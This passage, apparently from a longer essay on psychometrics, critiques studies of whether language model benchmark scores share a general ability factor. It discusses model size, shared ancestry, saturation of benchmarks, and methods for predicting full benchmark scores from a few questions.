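The effect may also be too small to notice. With an *m* of 0.05, the other abilities rise by only 8% of the trained ability's gain. Suppose a course improves arithmetic by half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting change in vocabulary at the usual significance level, an experiment would need about 9,000 people in each of its two groups. With an *m* of 0.08, it would need about 1,300 in each. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that learning in one area often helps only weakly in others, and mainly in related ones. Their model predicts weak transfer if the helping relationships are few and small,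 but a small experiment that found no transfer could not refute the model.

A defender of *g* could also explain a successful experiment by saying that the training had raised *g*. To test this, researchers would have to train different abilities in different groups. If training works through *g*, the gains in untrained abilities should be proportional to their *g* loadings, whichever ability the researchers train. In an uneven network, the gains should depend on how closely each ability is connected to the trained one. In the circle of ten, for example, the neighbours of the trained ability would gain a third as much as it did, and the ability on the opposite side would gain less than 1% as much.

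An ability's high loading on *g* doesn't mean that training it will improve other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated two networks of sixteen abilities. In the first, one ability strongly helped the other fifteen, and in the second, it strongly benefited from them. It had the highest loading in both. Training it would improve the others in the first network but have little effect on them in the second. This could explain why improving someone's working memory might not make her more intelligent, even though working memory correlates highly with *g*.

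Brain damage that destroys one skill and spares the rest is hard to reconcile with mutualism if abilities go on helping one another in adulthood. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that their model avoids the objection to Thomson's, because abilities that needed each other while they were growing can work independently afterwards. But in their equation the help never stops, so a permanent loss in one ability should slowly lower the others, by the same 22% in the stronger network. If the help does end with childhood, the model can account for such injuries, but then training an adult in one ability shouldn't raise the others.

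## A general factor in the scores of 591 language models

Spearman, Thomson and van der Maas all tried to explain correlations among people's test scores. Language models acquire their abilities differently, through training that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, so the human evidence can't show whether their scores also have a general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for one in the scores of 591 models. Their data are from March 2024, and most of the models were small even for that time. The study is out of date as a description of what AI can do, but its problems of method affect newer data just as much.

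### From 3,862 models to 591

The scores came from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone can download a model there, train it a little further or merge it with another, and upload the result under a new name. On 8 March 2024 the leaderboard listed 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of one another.

Ilić and Gignac used a clustering program to remove redundant models, which left 2,680. They dropped 264 that were no longer on the site three months later, and one whose name differed from another's only in capitalization. Among the remaining 2,415, they counted two models as duplicates if both had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. Removing the duplicates left 591.

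This crude filter can discard unrelated models of the same size, because any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other. It also keeps two versions of one model if their names are long and different. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results when they repeated the analysis on all 2,415 models and on 1,599 they had selected by judgement.

Nine of the twelve tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They covered law and ethics, health, miscellaneous facts, passages from European and American history, and several kinds of mathematics. The other three were HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a described scene), Winogrande (choosing which of two words completes a sentence) and GSM8K (school word problems in arithmetic). GSM8K was the only test that required a model to write its own answer. Five of the twelve tests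 were mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

### A stronger factor than in people

All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73 and a range of 0.35 to 0.99. The lowest was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, so similar content didn't guarantee a high correlation. The same was true of music and pitch in Spearman's school.

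| | 591 language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Variance due to the general factor | 66% | 40% to 50% |
| Omega hierarchical (share of the total score's variance due to the general factor) | 0.94 | mid to high 0.80s |

Ilić and Gignac give two main reasons for the difference. One is that the models' scores contain less error. Models don't get tired or lose concentration, so they can take very long tests. The median length here was 300 questions, and the median reliability was 0.97. The subtests of a Wechsler intelligence test have a reliability of about 0.88 according to its manual, and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting the human correlations for this unreliability would raise them to between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the figures used, so error may explain much of the gap but not all.

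The other reason is the narrow range of tests. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, which correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, are a fairer comparison than human tests of every kind. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because they had no spatial tests.

The published correlations show how far the choice of tests matters. The five mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, and the other seven at 0.91. The average correlation between the two groups is also 0.64. Spearman's 1904 check divides this between-group average by the square root of the product of the two within-group averages, which gives 0.84. This is clearly below 1, so the two groups have a lot in common but not everything. The total of the five mathematics scores would have correlated at 0.79 with the total of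 the other seven, which is similar to the agreement between two IQ tests for children.

The very high correlations among the non-mathematical tests may also be partly due to how the scores are distributed. On the two history tests and the three knowledge tests, many models score near the 25% expected from guessing, and many others score far above it. A split like this produces high correlations by itself. Suppose half the models average 25% on every test and the other half 75%, and that within each half the scores vary independently from test to test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Any two tests would correlate at 0.91, even though a model's score on one test would not help predict its rank within its half on another.

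### The factor model that failed

Ilić and Gignac had predicted that the twelve tests would show the structure psychologists find in people, with four group factors (fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) and a general factor above them. This factor model failed because its estimates of unexplained variance were negative for two of the group factors, which is impossible.

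They then used the data to choose a model. A model with a single factor fitted poorly, and so did one with two factors, which correlated at 0.78. Their final model had a general factor behind all twelve tests and one group factor for the reading and knowledge tests. It also had three extra links between pairs of similar tests, including one link they added on the basis of a diagnostic statistic. This model fitted acceptably on three of the four measures they had chosen and slightly missed the threshold on the fourth.

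Researchers who revise a factor model until it fits need new data to confirm it. The two larger samples can't provide that, because all three samples come from the same pool of 2,415 language models. The evidence for a strong general dimension still seems solid, because the positive correlations don't depend on the factor model and the two factors in the rejected version also had a great deal in common, but the exact figures of 66% and 0.94 are less certain.

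The final model has no group factor for mathematics, so anything that the five mathematics tests share counts as general ability, including skills that are useful only in mathematics. This may partly explain why a mathematics test had the highest loading, 0.96. Ilić and Gignac suggest instead that mathematics demands precision and error correction over many steps, which would help a model with other tasks too. They point out that arithmetic also has high loadings in people.

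Before the analysis, the researchers removed questions from some tests if they didn't correlate positively with the rest of the same test. As with human tests, this can't have created the correlations between different tests, but it does remove any question that better models tend to get wrong. Some of these questions probably have faulty answer keys, but others could be evidence that improvement isn't general.

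### Three factors in 2023

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and reached a different conclusion, that their abilities were "not monolithic". The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors together explained 82% of the variance. The factors represented comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (including mathematics) and language modelling in the strict sense (how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text).

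With so few models, the fit was poor, though a second statistical method gave much the same three factors. The factors correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. A general factor above the three is therefore possible, and the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

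Models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning given extra training to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The correlations don't prove that the training caused both differences, but this is plausible because the training pulls a model away from imitating ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac couldn't have seen this split because none of their twelve tests measured text prediction. The split may matter little in practice, since few users ask a model to predict text for its own sake, but it shows that a general factor can look stronger when a battery leaves out a kind of task.

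### Size as a common cause

Larger models generally do better. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor across 577 models, after they had excluded two unusually large ones. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and rose slowly from about 30 billion to 80 billion.

Size could therefore produce a positive manifold by itself, as age can among children. If pupils aged six to sixteen took the same tests, all the scores would correlate because older children do better on all of them. Even shoe size would correlate with arithmetic. Spearman adjusted his schoolboys' places for age to remove this effect.

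By a rough calculation, holding size constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. The calculation assumes that size affects each test only through the general factor. A test with the average loading of 0.81 would then correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44, and size alone would give two such tests a correlation of 0.44², or 0.19. The number of parameters therefore does not explain most of the general factor in these data. But it is an incomplete measure of scale, since developers can also train a model of the same size on more text. A measure that included the training data might explain more.

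Model size explains much more in the data from Burnell and colleagues. The logarithm of size correlated with comprehension at 0.70, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. The table compares the correlations between these three abilities before and after holding size constant.

| | Observed | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
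| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Little of the agreement between the three abilities remains. The 29 models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, whereas half of those on the 2024 leaderboard had 7.24 billion or fewer, so size could make more of a difference among the 29. With so few models, chance could also have affected all of these figures.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2026), argues that earlier researchers often measured size when they meant to measure ability. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 language models from a later version of the same leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles, using a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. This model fitted better than an ordinary factor model by measures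 that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had seemed to stand in for size disappeared. Calling the general factor a proxy for size seems too strong for Ilić and Gignac's data, however, because its correlation with size was 0.54, which means that a straight-line relationship with size leaves about 70% of its variance unexplained.

Even a general factor that was entirely due to size could rank models correctly, because a larger model might be better at everything. It would be less useful for choosing between two models of the same size, just as a test that mostly reflects age is little help in comparing two ten-year-olds. It would also be little help in predicting performance on tasks that larger models don't do better. Burnell and colleagues mention another large benchmark, BIG-bench, on which size was closely related to performance on some tasks and unrelated to it on others.

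### Models with shared ancestors

Most models on such a leaderboard are adaptations of a few originals. The median model has 7.24 billion parameters, the same as Mistral 7B, a freely available model that many people have modified. This suggests that a good part of the sample descends from Mistral 7B or its close relatives. Comparing names can't detect this shared ancestry.

Models derived from the same original inherit much of its performance on every test. If one original is good at both history and mathematics and another is bad at both, a hundred descendants of each will produce a high correlation between the two subjects, even though they amount to little more than two independent cases. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this objection but reply that data, training time and many technical choices also affect performance, so their 591 models are in practice the relatively unique ones available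 in early 2024.

This reply shows that the models differ, but not that they are independent, which the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume. For the correlation between size and general ability, Ilić and Gignac report a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.59. If the models carried only as much information as 30 unrelated ones, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.75. Nobody knows how many unrelated models the sample is equivalent to, and the number may differ from one test to another. The 2023 study has a similar problem, since 17 of its 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

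Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the available models change far faster than human abilities do. A factor loading estimated from one year's models may therefore be wrong for the next year's.

### Ability or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or something closer to school achievement. In another 2024 paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai had defined artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a *novel* standardised task. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may contain questions very similar to those in the tests. A high score could therefore reflect how much a model has learned about many subjects rather than an ability to work out something new.

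Ilić and Gignac compare the problem with the case of Watson, an IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed Watson for the game, and proposed giving such machines an unfamiliar set of intelligence tests written by experts. In the harder version of his challenge, the programmers couldn't add data or methods after seeing the tests. Ilić and Gignac think that recent language models may meet this condition to some extent, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But they note that the models often fail to generalise what they have learned.

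The positive manifold can't show whether the factor represents ability or achievement, because broad training would produce it as well as broad ability would. If the factor represents achievement, it should predict performance on untested tasks that resemble the training material, but it might not on tasks that don't. An evaluator can't check this with reading and knowledge tests alone, and so needs unfamiliar tasks too.

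### Newer models and unfamiliar tests

Later studies have also found a strong general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one factor common to all the benchmarks it analysed, but this factor did not fully explain how some pairs were related. For example, with the general factor held constant, models that did better on HellaSwag tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Krakauer also found only positive correlations, though the correlation between a programming benchmark and a knowledge benchmark was just 0.04. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis to extract several skills from benchmark scores, and stresses that the analogy with human testing is mathematical, not cognitive.

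Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks. These benchmarks are harder and more varied than the twelve from 2024. They include graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, long documents and multi-step tasks such as operating a computer by typed commands. The typed-command benchmark had a loading of 0.83, so the general factor isn't limited to exam questions. But Haznitrama and colleagues didn't adjust for the models' size or ancestry, so the earlier doubts remain.

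They then built NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from ones psychologists use with patients and volunteers. The first is Raven's matrices, presented either as pictures or as patterns of letters, digits and symbols. In the second, the model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it could already have ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule it must infer from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes without warning. In these last two tests, the researchers showed the models all their previous moves, because language models keep no memory between turns.

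Ten models, all released in 2025 and since superseded, took these tests. Their average scores on NeuroCognition correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks (the ten from the factor analysis and one with images). This supports Spearman's idea, because the new tasks look nothing like exam questions or programming, yet the models ranked similarly on them. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

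The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL, a freely available model, solved 49% of the picture puzzles and GPT-5 only 28%, while people average about 81%. The same kind of puzzle is a respected measure of *g* in people, so a test's loading among people is a poor guide to its loading among models.

Spearman's proviso about loadings covers this case. A defender of the general factor could also argue that the models failed at seeing rather than reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models sometimes described features that weren't in the picture, and Jensen's definition of a mental ability excludes tests that depend on the sharpness of the senses. But someone who wants a model to read charts or floor plans needs to know about such failures, whatever their cause, and couldn't have learned of them from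 the benchmark average.

The ranking could depend on the form of the answer even when the matrices are given as text instead of pictures. The models answered the same text puzzles twice, once by choosing from eight options and once by writing out the missing entry.

| | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |

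GPT-5 was the worst of these three in one format and the best in the other. Eleven of the twelve tests from 2024 were multiple-choice, so some of the agreement between their scores may come from the shared format.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared each new test with an outside benchmark that seemed to require the same ability. The picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. Without the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation falls to about 0.65. The box and card tests correlated at only 0.43 and 0.24 with their counterparts, and neither result was statistically significant. Matching tests by the ability they seemed to require therefore did not reliably identify tests that agree. To learn the new tests' loadings, an evaluator would have to give them to a set of models like the 156 in the factor analysis.

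## How the general factor changed between 2019 and 2025

Since loadings depend on the population, the general factor may change when a new kind of language model appears. A varied test that ranked last year's models accurately may then rank this year's inaccurately, and its users may not notice because it will still produce a ranking.

Krakauer looked for changes in the general factor across models released over nearly seven years. He concluded that it was strongest around the start of 2024 and has weakened since, as models have specialised. He has good evidence for a strong general factor, but his evidence for the decline comes from a handful of models and has simpler explanations.

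### Thirty-nine models in four periods

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 major models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to releases in December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most of the scores come from the developers' own reports. More than half of the table is empty, because the older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers have stopped reporting many of the older benchmarks for new models. Krakauer puts the filled share at 42%, though his count of 246 scores in 546 cells gives 45%.

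An analysis that needs complete data can therefore include only a few benchmarks and models. Nineteen models had scores on all five of MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component, PC1, accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores and gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights.

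Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with complete data, and analysed each period separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance due to PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, the factor peaked while every company took the same approach of training larger models on more text. It weakened when their approaches began to diverge, with training aimed at programming, the use of outside tools, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through many steps before they answer.

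The decline almost disappears when the periods are pooled. As Krakauer added the 22 models one by one in order of release, PC1 stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. He thinks the older models hide the decline.

### Taking out the passage of time

Pooling models from different years also has the opposite fault. Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models.

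To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The distances still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, down from about 0.87 before the adjustment. PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that score above the trend for their release date in arithmetic tend to do so in science too, so general progress over time doesn't explain the whole factor.

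Krakauer also obtained 77% for the models of April to September 2024 on the same five benchmarks, and he takes the match with the adjusted figure as a sign that the field is now less unified. But the adjusted figure comes from all 19 models, including those from the period when PC1 accounted for 92% of the variance, so it can't show a change within the sample.

### Too few models, too close together

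Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't establish a factor structure. The 64% in the last row of the table is close to what chance would produce, since unrelated benchmarks would give PC1 roughly 60% on average with four models. When he shuffled the scores of seven models to make the four benchmarks unrelated, PC1 still reached 64% or more in one shuffle out of twenty.

The fall from 92% to 80% deserves more attention because it compares only eight models with seven. Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain it, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the later one, and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which had the lowest general score of the 19 models with complete data.

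A narrower range of ability lowers correlations even if nothing else changes. Suppose a single factor produces correlations of 0.90 in the first group of models. If general ability varies 45% less (in standard deviations) in the second group, while specific abilities and errors vary as much as before, the correlations fall to 0.73, as they did in Krakauer's data. If general ability varies 71% less, they fall to 0.43. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its table of benchmark correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in the same order, while another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can easily differ from test to test.

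Scores near the ceiling have a similar effect. Between the two middle periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. Once the best models all score in the mid-nineties on a test, a few ambiguous questions can decide their order, and its results stop matching those of other tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes how such saturation keeps forcing researchers to replace old benchmarks with harder ones. Anyone who tracks the general factor over many years therefore has to change the tests or keep ones that no longer separate the best models.

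Both problems affect the paper's most striking correlation, the 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Early models have no MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison uses newer models, many of which do very well on HumanEval. Only nine models in this part of the analysis had scores on all six benchmarks, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.64 to 0.69.

### Reasoning against execution

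Krakauer also bases his case for specialisation on the correlations that remain after he subtracts PC1 from the scores. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of trade-offs that the general factor had hidden.

An average close to −0.25 is what the subtraction itself produces. With equal weights, PC1 amounts to a model's average on the five standardised benchmarks. After that average is taken away, each model's five remainders must add up to zero. If each remainder has a variance of *v* and the average covariance between two of them is *c*, then the variance of their sum is

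5v + 20c = 0

so c = −v/4, which makes the average correlation −0.25. The same would happen if the benchmarks measured nothing but general ability and random error.

The differences between pairs are more informative.

| Pair | After removing PC1 | After removing the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |

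Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution", meaning carrying out a procedure step by step. Even with 19 models, values of 0.59 or 0.53 would rarely arise by chance when the expected value is −0.25, so each pair probably shares something beyond PC1. But the right-hand column doesn't support his statement that gains in one kind of task come at the expense of the other. Models that were unusually good at arithmetic for their date also tended to be unusually good at science, though by a smaller margin.

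The benchmarks in each pair may group together because they are similarly difficult. Suppose three models, at equal steps of ability, score 55, 90 and 95 on an easy benchmark and 30, 40 and 75 on a hard one. Both benchmarks rank the models identically, and a single ability explains all the scores. But a straight line from the weakest model to the strongest would put the middle one at 75 on the easy benchmark and 52.5 on the hard one. Its actual scores are 15 points above the line on the easy benchmark and 12.5 points below it on the hard one. PC1 fits a straight line to each benchmark, so easy tests can end up in one group and hard tests in another even when they need the same ability. MATH and GPQA Diamond were the harder pair for most of these models.

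The groups were also unstable. When PC1 was calculated separately for each period, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond, which defines the reasoning group, fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed (−0.74 to −0.77). Krakauer attributes the fall to companies' different methods, but he had only seven models in each period.

He attaches most importance to a change in PC1's weights. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample turned the direction defined by the five benchmark weights by 6.4 degrees, more than adding any other model did. Such a turn barely affects how models rank, because PC1 is so dominant in these data that general scores calculated with the old and new weights would correlate at more than 0.999.

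### Larger samples from 2026

Later data still show a general factor, which suggests that reasoning models did not break it up. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. Each entry is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The benchmarks covered professional work, banking workflows and command-line tasks, as well as exam questions. PC1 accounted for 79% of the variance, and the second component was smaller than random data would typically produce. The four benchmarks closest to paid work did not form a separate factor.

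These results don't rule out a decline since early 2024, because Zhu used different benchmarks and included both strong and weak models. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the general factor was already breaking up in late 2024. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that a single factor was enough for their 156 models.

When Zhu set his analysis to extract three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. That rose to 94.5% when he replaced the scores with ranks, which removes much of the distortion from floors and ceilings. After adjusting for release date, he labelled the third factor "physics and hard reasoning". The three benchmarks with the highest loadings on it were also the three he singles out because most models score near the bottom, and their order was the same on both counts. This is what one would expect if the third factor partly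 reflects difficulty.

Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the influence of time remains very uncertain even with 96 entries.

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared scores on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and on repairing real software (SWE-bench) for 34 models from 2024 to 2026. The scores correlated at 0.72, so programming and scientific reasoning still rose together after reasoning models arrived. But the relationship was about five times as steep at Google as at DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's models shifted their emphasis from reasoning to programming.

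### The dimension called "Claudiness"

Companies' different priorities also appear in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. Its battery was more varied than Krakauer's and included operating a computer, understanding videos and playing a factory-building game. PC1 accounted for only about half the variance. A second component was at the edge of what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics.

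A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and noted that it matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on programming and other multi-step work.

A group factor in people reflects a shared ability, such as the verbal ability that verbal tests have in common. Claudiness, however, may combine good computer use with poor mathematics only because one company made that choice. Pupils at a school with an excellent Latin teacher and a weak mathematics department would show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's method may also have exaggerated the pattern, because it filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which will often have come from the same company.

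A company can also change its models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general score implied, but the recent Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had almost closed the gap in mathematics. A customer relying on the 2025 profile would have underestimated these two models at mathematics.

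### Why models improve together

Developers design each model to improve on the last. As Krakauer points out, they also know the benchmarks and try to do well on them, and they train their models on overlapping collections of internet text.

Shared training text can produce correlations between benchmarks only if some models learn more from it than others, because an advantage that is the same for every model doesn't affect a correlation. A collection of internet text contains history, arithmetic and programs, so a company that uses more of it, or filters it better, will raise its models' scores in all three. This resembles Thomson's explanation, with the text in place of his pool of bonds.

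Overlapping training also makes models less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In Krakauer's sample, 21 of the 39 models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has the same weakness as the 591 leaderboard models. The confidence interval for his nine models is therefore probably too narrow.

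Some evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions, and it suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points, their errors will still correlate at 0.80.

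Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to improve individually, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and companies can afford to work on them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's models improved at programming without becoming exceptional at mathematics. In that world, the general factor would last only as long as companies kept paying to improve everything at once, and it might not extend to a skill that no customer had asked for.

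## Predicting results on tasks that were not in the test

Krakauer, Zhu and Epoch AI looked for a general factor in scores they already had. Prediction is a harder test of Spearman's principle. If general ability matters throughout the task space, a tester should be able to forecast a model's results on some tasks from its results on others, and the size of her errors will show how far she can rely on the principle. A task's loading on the general factor limits how accurate the forecast can be. Forecasting is also harder with language models because the model a tester most wants to know about is usually better than all the models whose results she used to build the forecast.

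### A few questions in place of a whole benchmark

The easiest results to predict are those on other questions from the same benchmark. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used a five-step method to reduce six benchmarks, with 28,632 questions in total, to 858 questions, less than 3% of the original number. The six were MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and a set of science questions called ARC. The data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used, and included question-by-question results for 5,055 models that had taken all six.

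1. Discard questions that tell models apart badly. These are the ones that more than 95% of models get right, the ones on which models hardly differ, and the ones that don't correlate with the total score.
2. Draw 350 questions at random from each benchmark and use the models' scores on them to predict their scores on the whole benchmark. Do this 10,000 times and keep the set that predicts best for models left out of the fitting.
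3. Estimate the properties of each remaining question with item response theory, a standard method in human testing. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − d)), where θ is the model's ability, *d* reflects the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones.
4. Keep the questions that provide the most information, making sure that they cover the whole range of ability.
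5. Estimate each model's ability on each benchmark from its answers to these questions, and use all six abilities together to predict the six full scores.

Kipnis and colleagues checked the result on a tenth of the models, which they had set aside. The typical error (root mean square) for these models was 1.24 percentage points on a single benchmark and 0.58 points on the average of all six. They also found a single factor underlying the six abilities, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score.

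*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) had already replaced MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100 chosen ones. Kipnis and colleagues report that its estimates were within about 2 points of the full score on average.

Some of this success comes from random sampling and does not depend on Spearman's idea. A benchmark is a finite list, so a researcher can sample from it at random, as a pollster samples from a register of voters. If a model would get 70% of a long benchmark right, its score on 100 random questions will be within 5 points of that about two times in three, even if no two questions correlate. Correlations between questions help reduce this error to 1 or 2 points.

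Choosing the questions carefully also matters less than one might expect. When Kipnis and colleagues drew at most 200 questions at random from each benchmark, the median error was still below 3 points on every one.

### When the new models are better than the old ones

Kipnis and colleagues set aside models from the same leaderboard as the rest, so their error figures apply to models much like those already tested. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined what happens when new models are better than those already tested. They compared eleven prediction methods, including those from *tinyBenchmarks* but not *metabench*, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each.

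In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models were "known", so the methods could use their answers to every question. The rest were "new", and each method could use their answers to only 50 questions. In the second experiment, the known models were the weakest half and the new ones were the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

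| | New models similar to the known ones | New models stronger than the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| The main *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Plain average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, a simple regression on randomly chosen questions did better than the more elaborate *tinyBenchmarks* method. Using the best of 10,000 question sets hardly improved it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right questions matters little, and that the benefit comes from learning how scores on a few questions relate to the full score. They add that a plain average beats every other method when given twice as many questions. Their figures don't quite support this, since the plain average had an error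 of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50.

For stronger models, the regression's error was almost three times that of the plain average. Adding questions did little to help the regression. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0.

This is probably partly because a regression learns what range of scores to expect. Suppose the known models average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A score on 50 random questions has a chance error of about 7 points, so most of the variation in these scores comes from chance, and the best prediction moves only a third of the way from 50% towards the observed score. If a much stronger model then gets 80% of the 50 questions right, the regression will predict a score of 60% on the full test.

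In this example, the regression predicts the wrong scores for new models but still ranks them correctly, because it moves every predicted score towards 50% by the same rule. The regressions in the study gave each question its own weight, so they may have changed the ranking as well.

The corrected average avoids most of the problem. It starts from the new model's score on the sampled questions and uses the known models' answers to predict how the new model would do on every question. If the sampled questions look harder for the new model than the rest, the method raises the estimate. Prediction errors affect sampled and unsampled questions alike, so they largely cancel. The corrected average beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even with stronger models, but only by a small margin.

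Most of the methods also made larger errors on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from that of the known models. We should expect this from Spearman's proviso. A question's relation to the total score, like a test's loading, depends on the population, and a much stronger model doesn't belong to the population the tester has studied.

### One number for many benchmarks

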